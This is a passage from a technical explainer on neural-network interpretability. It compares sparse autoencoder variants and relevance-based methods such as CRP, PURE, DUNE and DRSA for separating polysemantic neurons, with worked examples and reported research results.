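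How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, that share rises to about 57%.

The wrong reading comes from the encoder, not the decoder vectors. The sum v₁ + v₂ reproduces the input exactly, and an algorithm that searched for the sparsest combination for each input would find it. An SAE's encoder instead computes its answer with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats encoder errors as a separate problem from a poor list of features.

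Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder because it can handle billions of activations and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. The network's own layers are about as simple as the encoder, so the next layer probably can't use a feature that takes a long search to find.

Rarity does not help separate two features that always occur together. In the example, the training data would contain (0.5, 0.87) but never v₁ or v₂ alone. A single feature pointing in that direction would reconstruct the input with an activation of 1, while separate features would need a total activation of 2. The penalty therefore favours the merged feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always coincide.

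### Other ways to keep most features off

The L1 penalty makes activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the best activation a is the one that minimises

(1 − a)² + λa,

which is a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE does best to report 0.9, although nothing interferes with the reading.

Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, and the loss contains only the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that this gave better reconstructions than the L1 penalty for the same number of active features. Researchers can also set that number directly, without searching for a suitable λ.

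But a fixed k allows the same number of features for simple and complicated inputs. With k = 1 in the two-neuron example, the SAE would have to drop one of the two features in the last row of the table. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead. With a batch of 1,000 tokens and an average of 32 features per token, it keeps the 32,000 largest activations in the batch, so some tokens can have more features than others.

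JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate this with the example of a feature whose reading is high when the feature is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. Suppose the readings are 1 and 0.2. A plain ReLU keeps the false 0.2. An offset of −0.2 removes it but also lowers the true reading to 0.8. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 sets the 0.2 to zero and leaves the 1 unchanged.

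The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE (the L0 penalty) is λ times the number of active features, however strongly they activate, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. This count is hard to train with because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use inputs whose readings fall close to the threshold to estimate how much a higher threshold would reduce both accuracy and the penalty.

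In tests on the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as top-k SAEs with the same number of active features. Features from both were about equally easy to interpret in evaluations by people and by language models. Both kinds also had a few features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features and only one active at a time (k = 1) could reconstruct everything by having a feature for every possible activation, which would explain nothing. Artificial data allows a direct test because researchers know the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 true features, in which a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them when k was 20 but only 23.4% when k was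 50, even though allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier.

No variant has replaced the others. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also penalised features that were active too often and used a "Matryoshka" loss, which requires the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activation by itself. This encourages broad features early in the list and finer ones later. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to lists of numbers that describe places on Earth, and still compares the L1 version with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

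### Working out what a feature represents

Training produces a numbered list of unnamed decoder vectors. Researchers usually then look at the inputs that activate each feature most, as in the Activation Maximization method from the previous section.

Because there are thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model examine them. Cunningham and colleagues measured each feature's activation on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and took the 20 with the highest activations. They showed GPT-4 five of these, with the activation on each token, and asked it to describe what the feature responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations was the feature's interpretability score.

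For the first five features in one layer's list, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. A description can sound specific and still predict poorly. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, while "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55.

The strongest examples can also make a feature look simpler than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning until someone checks their weaker activations, so they sampled examples from the whole range of activations. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens that activate the feature strongly and 25% of those that barely activate it.

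A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well, although the feature was inactive for most uses of the word. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weak evidence if it is based only on selected activating examples. They ask that the label also predict the feature's activity on new examples, including near misses where the feature should be inactive.

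The decoder vector provides separate evidence, because it shows what the feature adds to the layer. Researchers can multiply it by the network's output weights to estimate which next tokens the feature makes more likely. They can also subtract the feature and run the rest of the network to see what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues did this with a feature that was active on apostrophes, it mainly made a following "s" less likely, as in "let's".

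### The first results in language models

The two papers that introduced this approach to language models in 2023 compared SAE features with different kinds of neurons. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored the interpretability of 150 units of each kind: SAE features, the stream's coordinates, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

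SAE features scored far higher for interpretability than the alternatives in the early layers. Their advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no lead in the last layer. The residual stream's coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions. Since the residual stream has no strongly privileged basis, this comparison is weak evidence about neurons in layers that do have one, such as MLP layers.

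Their results for MLP neurons were mixed. Many SAE features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others died. In an SAE with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to score, so the SAE had fewer usable units than the layer had neurons.

The researchers also tested whether the features affected the model's predictions. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on the same text with another name in place of "Bob", and copied some of the feature activations from that run into the original one. They needed to change fewer SAE features than PCA directions to bring the model's prediction equally close to its prediction for the text with the other name. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

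Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons more directly. They used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 features. One of the researchers rated examples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rating covered how well an explanation fitted the inputs and the effect on the output, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not suggest any explanation for the typical neuron.

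Anthropic's language model Claude also predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons. In another test, Claude used an explanation of a unit to judge whether the unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap is smaller than in the human ratings, but the test covered many more units.

Someone looking only at neurons would have missed the Arabic feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up only a small fraction of its examples. Removing the SAE feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Because the SAE had learned the feature without using the model's output, this was good evidence that the model used the feature.

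A layer's activations also reflect patterns in the text, so an SAE might find interpretable features even in a network that had learned nothing. To check, the researchers randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained another SAE on its activations. This SAE found many features for single tokens, such as "file", but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The richer features in the original model therefore depended on what it had learned.

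### What the training objective leaves out

The loss of a standard SAE combines the error in reconstructing a layer's activations with a sparsity penalty. It doesn't include the network's output or any measure of a feature's importance to a prediction, whereas CRP starts from an output.

Suppose an activation contains two features at right angles, a background texture with strength 3 and a tumour with strength 0.5, and the classifier's output depends only on the tumour. Leaving out the texture adds 9 to the squared error, while leaving out the tumour adds only 0.25. If λ is 1 or more, the L1 version minimizes its loss by leaving out the tumour, because including it would add more to the penalty than it would take off the squared error.

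*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) argues that reconstruction is the wrong goal. In its *end-to-end* SAEs, the reconstruction replaces the layer's activation, and the rest of the network runs with its weights fixed. The loss keeps the sparsity penalty but replaces the reconstruction error with a comparison of the network's resulting and original outputs. This comparison uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

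An SAE trained to match the network's output could still change how the network computes it, for example by learning a feature that produces the right output through a part of the network that normally does something else. Braun and colleagues found that with this kind of SAE, activations in later layers differed much more from the originals than with a standard SAE, so they tested another version that is also trained to reproduce the activations of all later layers. The table compares one SAE of each kind, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

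| What the SAE has to match | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| This layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end versions preserved the model's performance at least as well as the standard SAE, while using about half as many active features or fewer. Braun and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs use part of their capacity for features that matter little to the output. However, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. It also weakens the check that Bricken and colleagues relied on, because a feature's effect on the output is no longer independent of how the SAE learned it.

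The difference may be easier to remove than these numbers suggest. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and added a term for the model's output to the training loss only for the last 25 million tokens, at most a tenth of a typical training run. This removed 20–50% of the increase in the model's loss caused by the SAE. In most settings, it did as well as full end-to-end training in about half the time. Even a very small adjustment to a finished SAE gave more than half of the benefit, which suggests that standard SAEs had already learned largely useful features and shared an error that was easy to correct. Tests of the features themselves gave mixed results. Some SAEs became better at isolating known concepts but worse at removing a misleading clue from a classifier.

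*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) leaves the reconstruction loss as it is and changes which features a top-k SAE keeps. It ranks them by

aᵢ(1 + β|vᵢ · g|),

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the layer's activations, and β sets how much the gradient counts. A weakly active feature can therefore displace a stronger one if a small change along its decoder vector would affect the model's loss more. In the example above, this could save the tumour feature.

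Both approaches use the network's output to determine which features an SAE learns, but the trained SAE still provides only feature activations. Measuring how much a feature for fur contributed to the label "dog" in one photograph requires a separate attribution step.

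## How does relevance-based explanation handle neurons with several meanings?

Relevance-based methods keep polysemantic neurons instead of replacing them with new units, as an SAE does. They use a backward pass to work out which of a neuron's meanings was present. CRP can do some of this without changes. Later methods use relevance to split a neuron into parts or to find directions that several neurons share.

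### What CRP can separate by class

RelMax can collect separate example images for each class, as it did for the channel that responds to red in strawberries and ambulances. Achtibat and colleagues also examined channel 361 in one layer of VGG-16, which responds to thin white strokes. For "safe", "whistle", "can opener" and several other classes, the most relevant images contain a watermark in fine white lettering. The channel detects whiskers for "puma" and the web for "spider web". The conditional heatmaps mark the strokes in each picture, including watermarks that are hard to see.

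The channel is still one unit with one score, and sorting by class can't separate two meanings that support the same class. In the small network from earlier, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ responds to both fur (x₁) and wheels (x₂), and both raise the same output. The most relevant images for that output would mix dogs and cars. A heatmap might show which part of each image mattered, but a person would still have to sort the images.

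### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, automatically separates a neuron's meanings. It assumes that each meaning activates the neuron through a different circuit, a set of units and connections in the layers below. It can then distinguish two images that activate the neuron equally by comparing which lower-layer units produced the activation.

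The method starts with the 100 images that activate neuron k most strongly. For each image, it calculates how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed:

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ.

This is the gradient shortcut for basic LRP from the section on CRP, but it starts at neuron k and goes back only one layer. It gives each image a list of contributions, called its attribution vector. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts these vectors into a chosen number of clusters, called *virtual neurons*, placing each vector in the cluster whose average is nearest.

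Suppose four photographs all give h₁ an activation of 4.5. Both of h₁'s weights are 1, so each photograph's attribution vector consists of its amounts of fur and wheels.

| Photograph | Activation of h₁ | Attribution to fur and wheels | Virtual neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4.5 | (4, 0.5) | Fur |
| Dog in a cart | 4.5 | (3.5, 1) | Fur |
| Car with a dog inside | 4.5 | (1, 3.5) | Wheels |
| Car | 4.5 | (0.5, 4) | Wheels |

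The activations can't distinguish these photographs, but the attribution vectors form two clusters, with averages of (3.75, 0.75) and (0.75, 3.75). To explain a new photograph, PURE calculates its attribution vector and finds the nearest average. It assigns each photograph entirely to one cluster, so a photograph with a vector of (2.5, 2), which is nearer to the first average, counts as fur even though wheels supplied almost half of the activation.

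Splitting a neuron by its inputs can separate meanings that a new list of units for the same layer could not. The first section described an on-off neuron that fires for either of two features, A and B, so its activation doesn't indicate which one was present. The layer below may still contain that information, in which case PURE can separate A from B. Later layers still can't distinguish A from B using this neuron's activation. Virtual neurons therefore describe different causes of an activation, and the rest of the network may treat those causes the same way.

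The assumption that each meaning has its own circuit can fail in two ways. A neuron with a single meaning may have several causes, as when a dog neuron responds to either a snout or a tail, and PURE might split it unnecessarily. Two meanings may also depend on the same lower-layer neurons if those are polysemantic themselves. Their attribution vectors would then look alike, so PURE would not separate them.

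### Do the virtual neurons make sense?

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It separated the meanings of one neuron in ResNet-50 into hairy dogs and mazes, those of another into lipstick and boars, and those of a third into printed letters and orcas. Other neurons had only one meaning, such as chains or seashores.

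They compared PURE with an older method from *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023). The older method also starts with a neuron's 100 most activating images, but clusters them by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, averaged over image positions. The average of each cluster, scaled to length 1, is a "concept vector". It is a direction in activation space, like an SAE's decoder vector, and usually involves many neurons.

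O'Mahony and colleagues tested activation clustering on the classifier Inception V3. One neuron's images separated into apples and sports scenes. Three other images with a net-like pattern formed their own cluster, which the method discarded because it had fewer than five images. Eight people, three of them experts, looked at sets of images for concepts from the first eight neurons. They always identified the one image that didn't belong, and agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. The clusters looked coherent to the participants, but the study was small and didn't test whether the network uses the concepts.

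To compare PURE with activation clustering, Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and measured the CLIP distances within and between clusters. PURE's clusters were more compact and farther apart than those from activation clustering. They were nearly as well separated as clusters made by using another image model, DINOv2, to compare the cropped images directly, whose separation served as an approximate upper limit. PURE did better than activation clustering on all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters.

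The likely reason is that a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contained aeroplanes or boats, which changed the layer's activations and had little to do with this neuron. PURE ignores most such differences because it only counts what contributed to the neuron. The test favours this, since CLIP saw cropped images while both clustering methods worked from full ones. It would be useful to know how well activation clustering does using only activations from the relevant part of the image.

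CLIP is also an imperfect measure of whether a split is good. One ResNet-50 neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and dogs in separate groups, although the neuron may be detecting the same thing in both. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a good split should follow visual differences or differences that are relevant to the model. PURE can also split a neuron badly when many of its images come from one class, such as lacewings. Those images are so similar that they can form one cluster, leaving all the others in the second.

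### How many meanings does a neuron have?

PURE users have to choose the number of clusters, and k-means will split even a neuron with one meaning. Some ResNet-50 neurons appeared to have three meanings, so using two clusters left some meanings mixed. O'Mahony and colleagues instead choose how different two groups must be to count as separate. One neuron they studied responds to underwater scenes. A strict threshold separates scuba divers from coral and other scenery, while a looser one keeps them together, and neither grouping is clearly wrong.

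Estimates of how common polysemantic neurons are vary. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed. Dreyer and colleagues found that clustering made a large difference for only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) used a newer method that split 673 of the 768 neurons in a layer of DINOv2. Because the networks and methods differ, we can't use these figures to determine which network has more polysemantic neurons.

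### Turning virtual neurons into real ones

PURE leaves the network unchanged and only labels a neuron's activations. A virtual neuron therefore has no separate activation, which makes it hard to use other tools on it, such as generating an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) splits a channel with several meanings by dividing its incoming weights between new channels. The method targets channels that are relevant to two classes but receive their relevance from different lower channels for each class. In ResNet-50, for example, channel 1660 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The average attribution vectors for these two classes had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Hesse and colleagues count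 a channel as polysemantic if this similarity is below 0.5.

They then made two copies of the channel and removed from each the connections that mainly served the other class. A third channel corrects for the connections that both copies still share, so the network's output stays the same. Across all such channels in the second-to-last layer, the new channels had 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their own class, and −9% and −21% on images of the other class. But the method needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time.

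DUNE needs no labels and determines the number of parts automatically. It clusters contribution vectors as PURE does, but first scales them to the same length so that only each input's relative contribution matters. If an input of the neuron contributes much more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's part gets the input's whole weight. If no cluster or group of clusters clearly dominates, all the parts share the weight equally.

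For h₁, one part would get the connection to fur and the other the connection to wheels. The photograph with a vector of (2.5, 2), which PURE assigned entirely to fur, would activate the two parts at 2.5 and 2, which add up to the original activation of 4.5. The parts' activations add up to the original for any neuron and input, because the parts' weights add up to the original weights.

DINOv2 kept its classification accuracy of 84.3% when DUNE's parts replaced the original neurons. Bağcı and colleagues also scored the similarity of each unit's 100 most activating images on a scale from 0 to 100. The original neurons scored 36, the best SAE the team trained scored 57, and DUNE's parts scored 65. Dividing the weights at random did much worse, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more units.

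In small language models, DUNE also preserved the network's computation, but its advantage in interpretability was less clear. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, it did best on a test of predicting how strongly a unit responds to new text, but some SAEs or related methods did better on the other three tests. DUNE split one neuron that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose into 24 parts, far more than the two that PURE used in most of its experiments.

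### Channels that look the same but do different things

Several neurons or channels can also share a meaning. To shorten an explanation, an analyst can safely treat them as a single unit and add up their relevance only if the network uses them in the same way.

Achtibat and colleagues looked for groups of similar channels in a late layer of VGG-16. For each pair of channels, they used cosine similarity to compare where and how strongly the two were active on the same images, then averaged the results over both channels' example images. One group responded to buttons, keys and small tiles.

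Four of these channels were active on the same parts of a photograph, but CRP gave them different relevance depending on the class.

| Channel | What it mainly represents | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | None or slightly negative |

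Channel 446 seems to be of little use for either class, but it is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". The network appears to use small differences among the channels to distinguish devices that all have buttons.

Adding up the channels' scores would hide their differences. If the four channels had relevances of 3, 2, −4 and 0 for a remote control, the total for "buttons" would be only 1, even though individual contributions were large. CRP can draw one heatmap for a group, but it doesn't identify which channels belong together. The four-channel example shows that similar activations are not enough to justify merging channels, but it covers only one group in one layer, so it doesn't show how often channels are redundant.

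### Learning directions from relevance

Splitting each neuron separately doesn't solve the problem of meanings shared between neurons either. In the rotated layer from the first section, fur is (0.71, 0.71) and wheels are (−0.71, 0.71), while the output is the amount of fur. Neuron 1 is most active for fur without wheels, so its strongest images form a single fur cluster. Neuron 2 has one cluster for fur and another for wheels, so splitting produces two fur units, one from each neuron, with nothing to connect them.

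The scores are wrong as well. A photograph with one unit of fur and half a unit of wheels activates neurons 1 and 2 at 0.35 and 1.06, and they get 0.25 and 0.75 of the output. If we split neuron 2's credit by its inputs, fur gets 0.5 and wheels get 0.25. Adding neuron 1's credit to fur brings fur to 0.75 and leaves wheels at 0.25, although wheels have no effect on the output. The error comes from neuron 1, where wheels cancelled part of the fur signal, which the images that most strongly activate it could not have shown.

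*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) scores directions instead of neurons. Let a be the layer's activations. A second list, c, contains each neuron's relevance divided by its activation, which measures how strongly the output responds to that neuron. The relevance of a direction u of length 1 is

R = (u · a)(u · c).

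In the example, c is (0.71, 0.71), the output's weights. For the fur direction, u · a and u · c are both 1, so its relevance is 1. For the wheels direction, u · a is 0.5 but u · c is 0, so its relevance is 0. If a set of directions at right angles covers the whole activation space, their relevances add up to the same total as the neurons' relevances. Chormai and colleagues can therefore insert a step in the network that rotates the activations into these directions and back. The output doesn't change, and a backward pass through one direction produces a conditional heatmap, just as a pass through one channel does in CRP.

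Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), one of the two methods in the paper, finds the direction or directions with the highest average relevance. Ordinary principal component analysis instead finds directions with strong activations, whether or not they affect the output.

But the direction with the most relevance isn't necessarily a feature. If we tilt the fur direction by 13 degrees towards wheels, its relevance for the photograph above rises from 1 to 1.06, and the relevance of the direction at right angles to it is −0.06. When wheels are common in the training images, PRCA will return such a tilted direction.

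The other method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), tries to separate several concepts. It divides the activation space into *subspaces*, each with one or more directions, and adjusts them so that every subspace is highly relevant for some images. Suppose fur and wheels now both raise the output, and one photograph has two units of fur and another has two units of wheels.

| Choice of directions | Relevance of first direction in the two photographs | Relevance of second direction | DRSA's objective |
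|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and wheels | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1.41 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |

The rotated choice puts all the relevance on one direction and none on the other. DRSA's objective penalises this imbalance, so training favours separate directions for fur and wheels.

Chormai and colleagues usually ran DRSA separately for each class, using 10,000 activations from 500 training images. For "basketball" in VGG-16, the heatmaps for four subspaces mostly marked the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. Researchers can also analyse related classes together. Across six kinds of butterfly, one of eight subspaces represented the white-dotted texture that monarchs and admirals share, and another represented the orange and black pattern of monarchs alone.

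The researchers tested how well the subspaces separate an explanation by removing the most relevant patches for all four subspaces in parallel and measuring how quickly the class output fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. For VGG-16, the ordinary heatmap scored 5.97, random subspaces 4.07, subspaces learned from activations alone 3.20, and DRSA 2.81. The score for random subspaces suggests that much of the improvement comes from using several heatmaps instead of one. Using relevance to learn the subspaces helped further in VGG-16, but not in NFNet-F0, a newer network, where DRSA and the subspaces learned from activations alone both scored 1.96.

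Subspaces score well on this test when they mark different parts of a picture, so it can't show whether DRSA separates two properties of the same surface, such as colour and texture. A clear heatmap also doesn't guarantee that a subspace contains only one thing. For the class "carton", one subspace mostly tracked watermarks with Chinese characters, and its relevance distinguished well between images with and without them, but it also carried contributions unrelated to the watermark.

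### What remains in superposition

Subspace analysis can undo a rotation, but its directions must be at right angles, so it can't find more of them than the layer has neurons. That is too few for features in superposition, such as the three in the previous section's two-neuron layer:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the first learned direction is v₁, the second has to be (0, 1). Feature 2 then has readings of −0.5 on the first direction and 0.87 on the second, while feature 3 has −0.5 and −0.87. Two perpendicular directions cannot give each of the three features its own direction, but an SAE with three decoder vectors can.

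Running DRSA separately for each class relaxes this limit somewhat, because each class can have its own set of directions. A thousand classes with four subspaces each would produce 4,000 subspaces, but the method doesn't determine which of them represent the same feature. In VGG-16, each subspace also spans 128 dimensions, so it can contain many features.

PURE and DUNE can split every neuron into several parts, so they don't have the same numerical limit. In the three-feature layer, however, feature 3 makes both neurons' activations negative, so it never appears among either neuron's most strongly activating images and neither method would find it. If an analyst also collected the images with the lowest activations, feature 3 would appear in both neurons, together with feature 2 in one and alone in the other. The analyst would still have to work out that the same feature appears in both.

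Features that activate a neuron weakly are easy to miss for a similar reason. For example, the top 100 examples for the mixed-language neuron closest to Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature might contain no Arabic. DUNE reduces this risk by using up to 400,000 examples per neuron in its main image experiments.

More examples don't help join parts of different neurons that represent the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that DUNE may produce such parts because it splits each neuron independently. They suggest removing parts whose activations are strongly correlated, but the remaining parts would no longer add up exactly to the original neurons.

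## How well do sparse autoencoders separate mixed meanings?

A blinded rater found Bricken and colleagues' SAE features far easier to explain than neurons, but such ratings depend on which examples the rater sees. Later researchers used labelled text to measure how much units mix meanings. They also found less mixing in SAE features, but they discovered problems that rating features one at a time can't reveal.

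### Comparing activations across concepts

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model Gemma-2-2B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on the same model. The comparison uses five datasets of labelled text, such as news stories on four topics and words from four parts of speech. The paper uses "neurons" to mean coordinates of the model's residual stream.

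For each concept, one study listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated what share of the units on at least one list appeared on every list. For parts of speech, the share was about 38% for the model's coordinates and 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features.

A unit on several lists may still distinguish the concepts, for example if it is weakly active for sport and strongly active for business. The researchers therefore also compared the full range of each unit's activations, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

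D = √( [H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k ).

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations for concept i, M is the average of these distributions, and k is the number of concepts. H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the k distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap.

Suppose a unit can only be high or low, and is high for 75% of sports stories and 25% of business stories. The two levels are equally likely when averaged over both topics, so the entropy is 1 bit. Within each topic the entropy is 0.81 bits, so D = √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.43. A layer's score is the average D over its units.

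| Dataset | Gemma's coordinates | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

These SAEs had 116 and 93 active features per input. SAEs of the same widths with more active features scored lower, but still higher than the model's coordinates. The SAE for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also scored higher than that model's coordinates on all five datasets.

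The researchers then tried to make the model lose one concept while keeping the others. Their method multiplies each activation by one minus the probability that it came from the unwanted concept. To remove sport in the example above, it would cut a high activation to a quarter of its value and a low one to three quarters. On news topics, applying this method to the model's coordinates lowered accuracy on the unwanted topic by 35 percentage points more than on the others. With the larger SAE, the difference was 60 points. SAEs gave more precise results in 38 of 40 comparisons when the researchers used this method, but in only 19 of 40 when they set the most active units to zero instead. So the better separation helps only if the intervention takes the strength of each activation into account.

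The separability scores are biased towards sparse units, because a unit automatically scores 1 if all of its activations come from one concept. If a feature fires on only two stories, drawn at random from four equally common topics, there is a one in four chance that both share a topic, whereas a coordinate that is active on every input always has activations from all four. This bias may also partly explain why SAEs with fewer active features scored higher.

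The concepts are also broad. A feature that responds to both football and chess would look clean because both are sport. A feature that responds only to percentages would look mixed because percentages occur in both business and sports stories. As in Cunningham and colleagues' study, the comparison is with coordinates of the residual stream, so we learn little from it about neurons in MLP layers.

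### Giving a unit several descriptions

Mixed meanings are easy to miss if each unit gets only one description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) give each unit five. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and uses a language model to describe each cluster. Unlike PURE, in the previous section, which sorts inputs by what caused the activation, PRISM sorts them by what the texts are about, so it may put texts in different clusters even when the unit detects the same thing in them.

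Kopf and colleagues tested units from four models, using five descriptions for each unit. If a unit has only one meaning, its descriptions should resemble one another. The descriptions were most alike for Gemma Scope's SAE features, in every layer they examined. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, got descriptions about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

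Yet the descriptions of SAE features predicted activations less well. A language model wrote new texts to fit each description, and the researchers measured how often the unit was more active on these texts than on ordinary text.

| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MLP neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 |
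| Gemma Scope, SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than SAE features. But the two come from different models, which may explain the difference. The score may also be unfair to sparse units, because under the paper's definition a tie counts against the description, and an SAE feature that is off for both texts produces a tie. That might explain how an average could fall below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

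The best-of-five results also need a comparison, because five attempts are more likely to succeed than one. For GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons still scored 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the correct descriptions. An older method with one description per neuron scored 0.64, about the same as PRISM's average.

### Splitting and absorption

Spelling is a stricter test of what a feature stands for, because we know exactly which words start with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to identify a word's first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for SAE features that did the same.

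For the letter L, one SAE had two such features, one for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This is *feature splitting*, in which a larger or sparser SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it a serious problem. Both features are easy to recognise, and an analyst can use them together to detect either form of the letter. But splitting means the list of units depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the model.

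*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". Instead, a feature for variants of the word "short" was active. Its decoder vector contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its decoder vector, ablating it had little effect.

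The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors p and c, and each has strength 1 when the word is "short".

| How the SAE represents "short" | Active features | Total activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature along p, another along c | 2 | 2 | p + c |
| One feature along (p + c)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | p + c |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty. It requires the "starts with S" feature to stay off for "short". An SAE tends to merge features that always occur together, but "starts with S" often occurs without "short", so the SAE keeps a separate feature for it that doesn't activate on "short".

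Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption with artificial data containing four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

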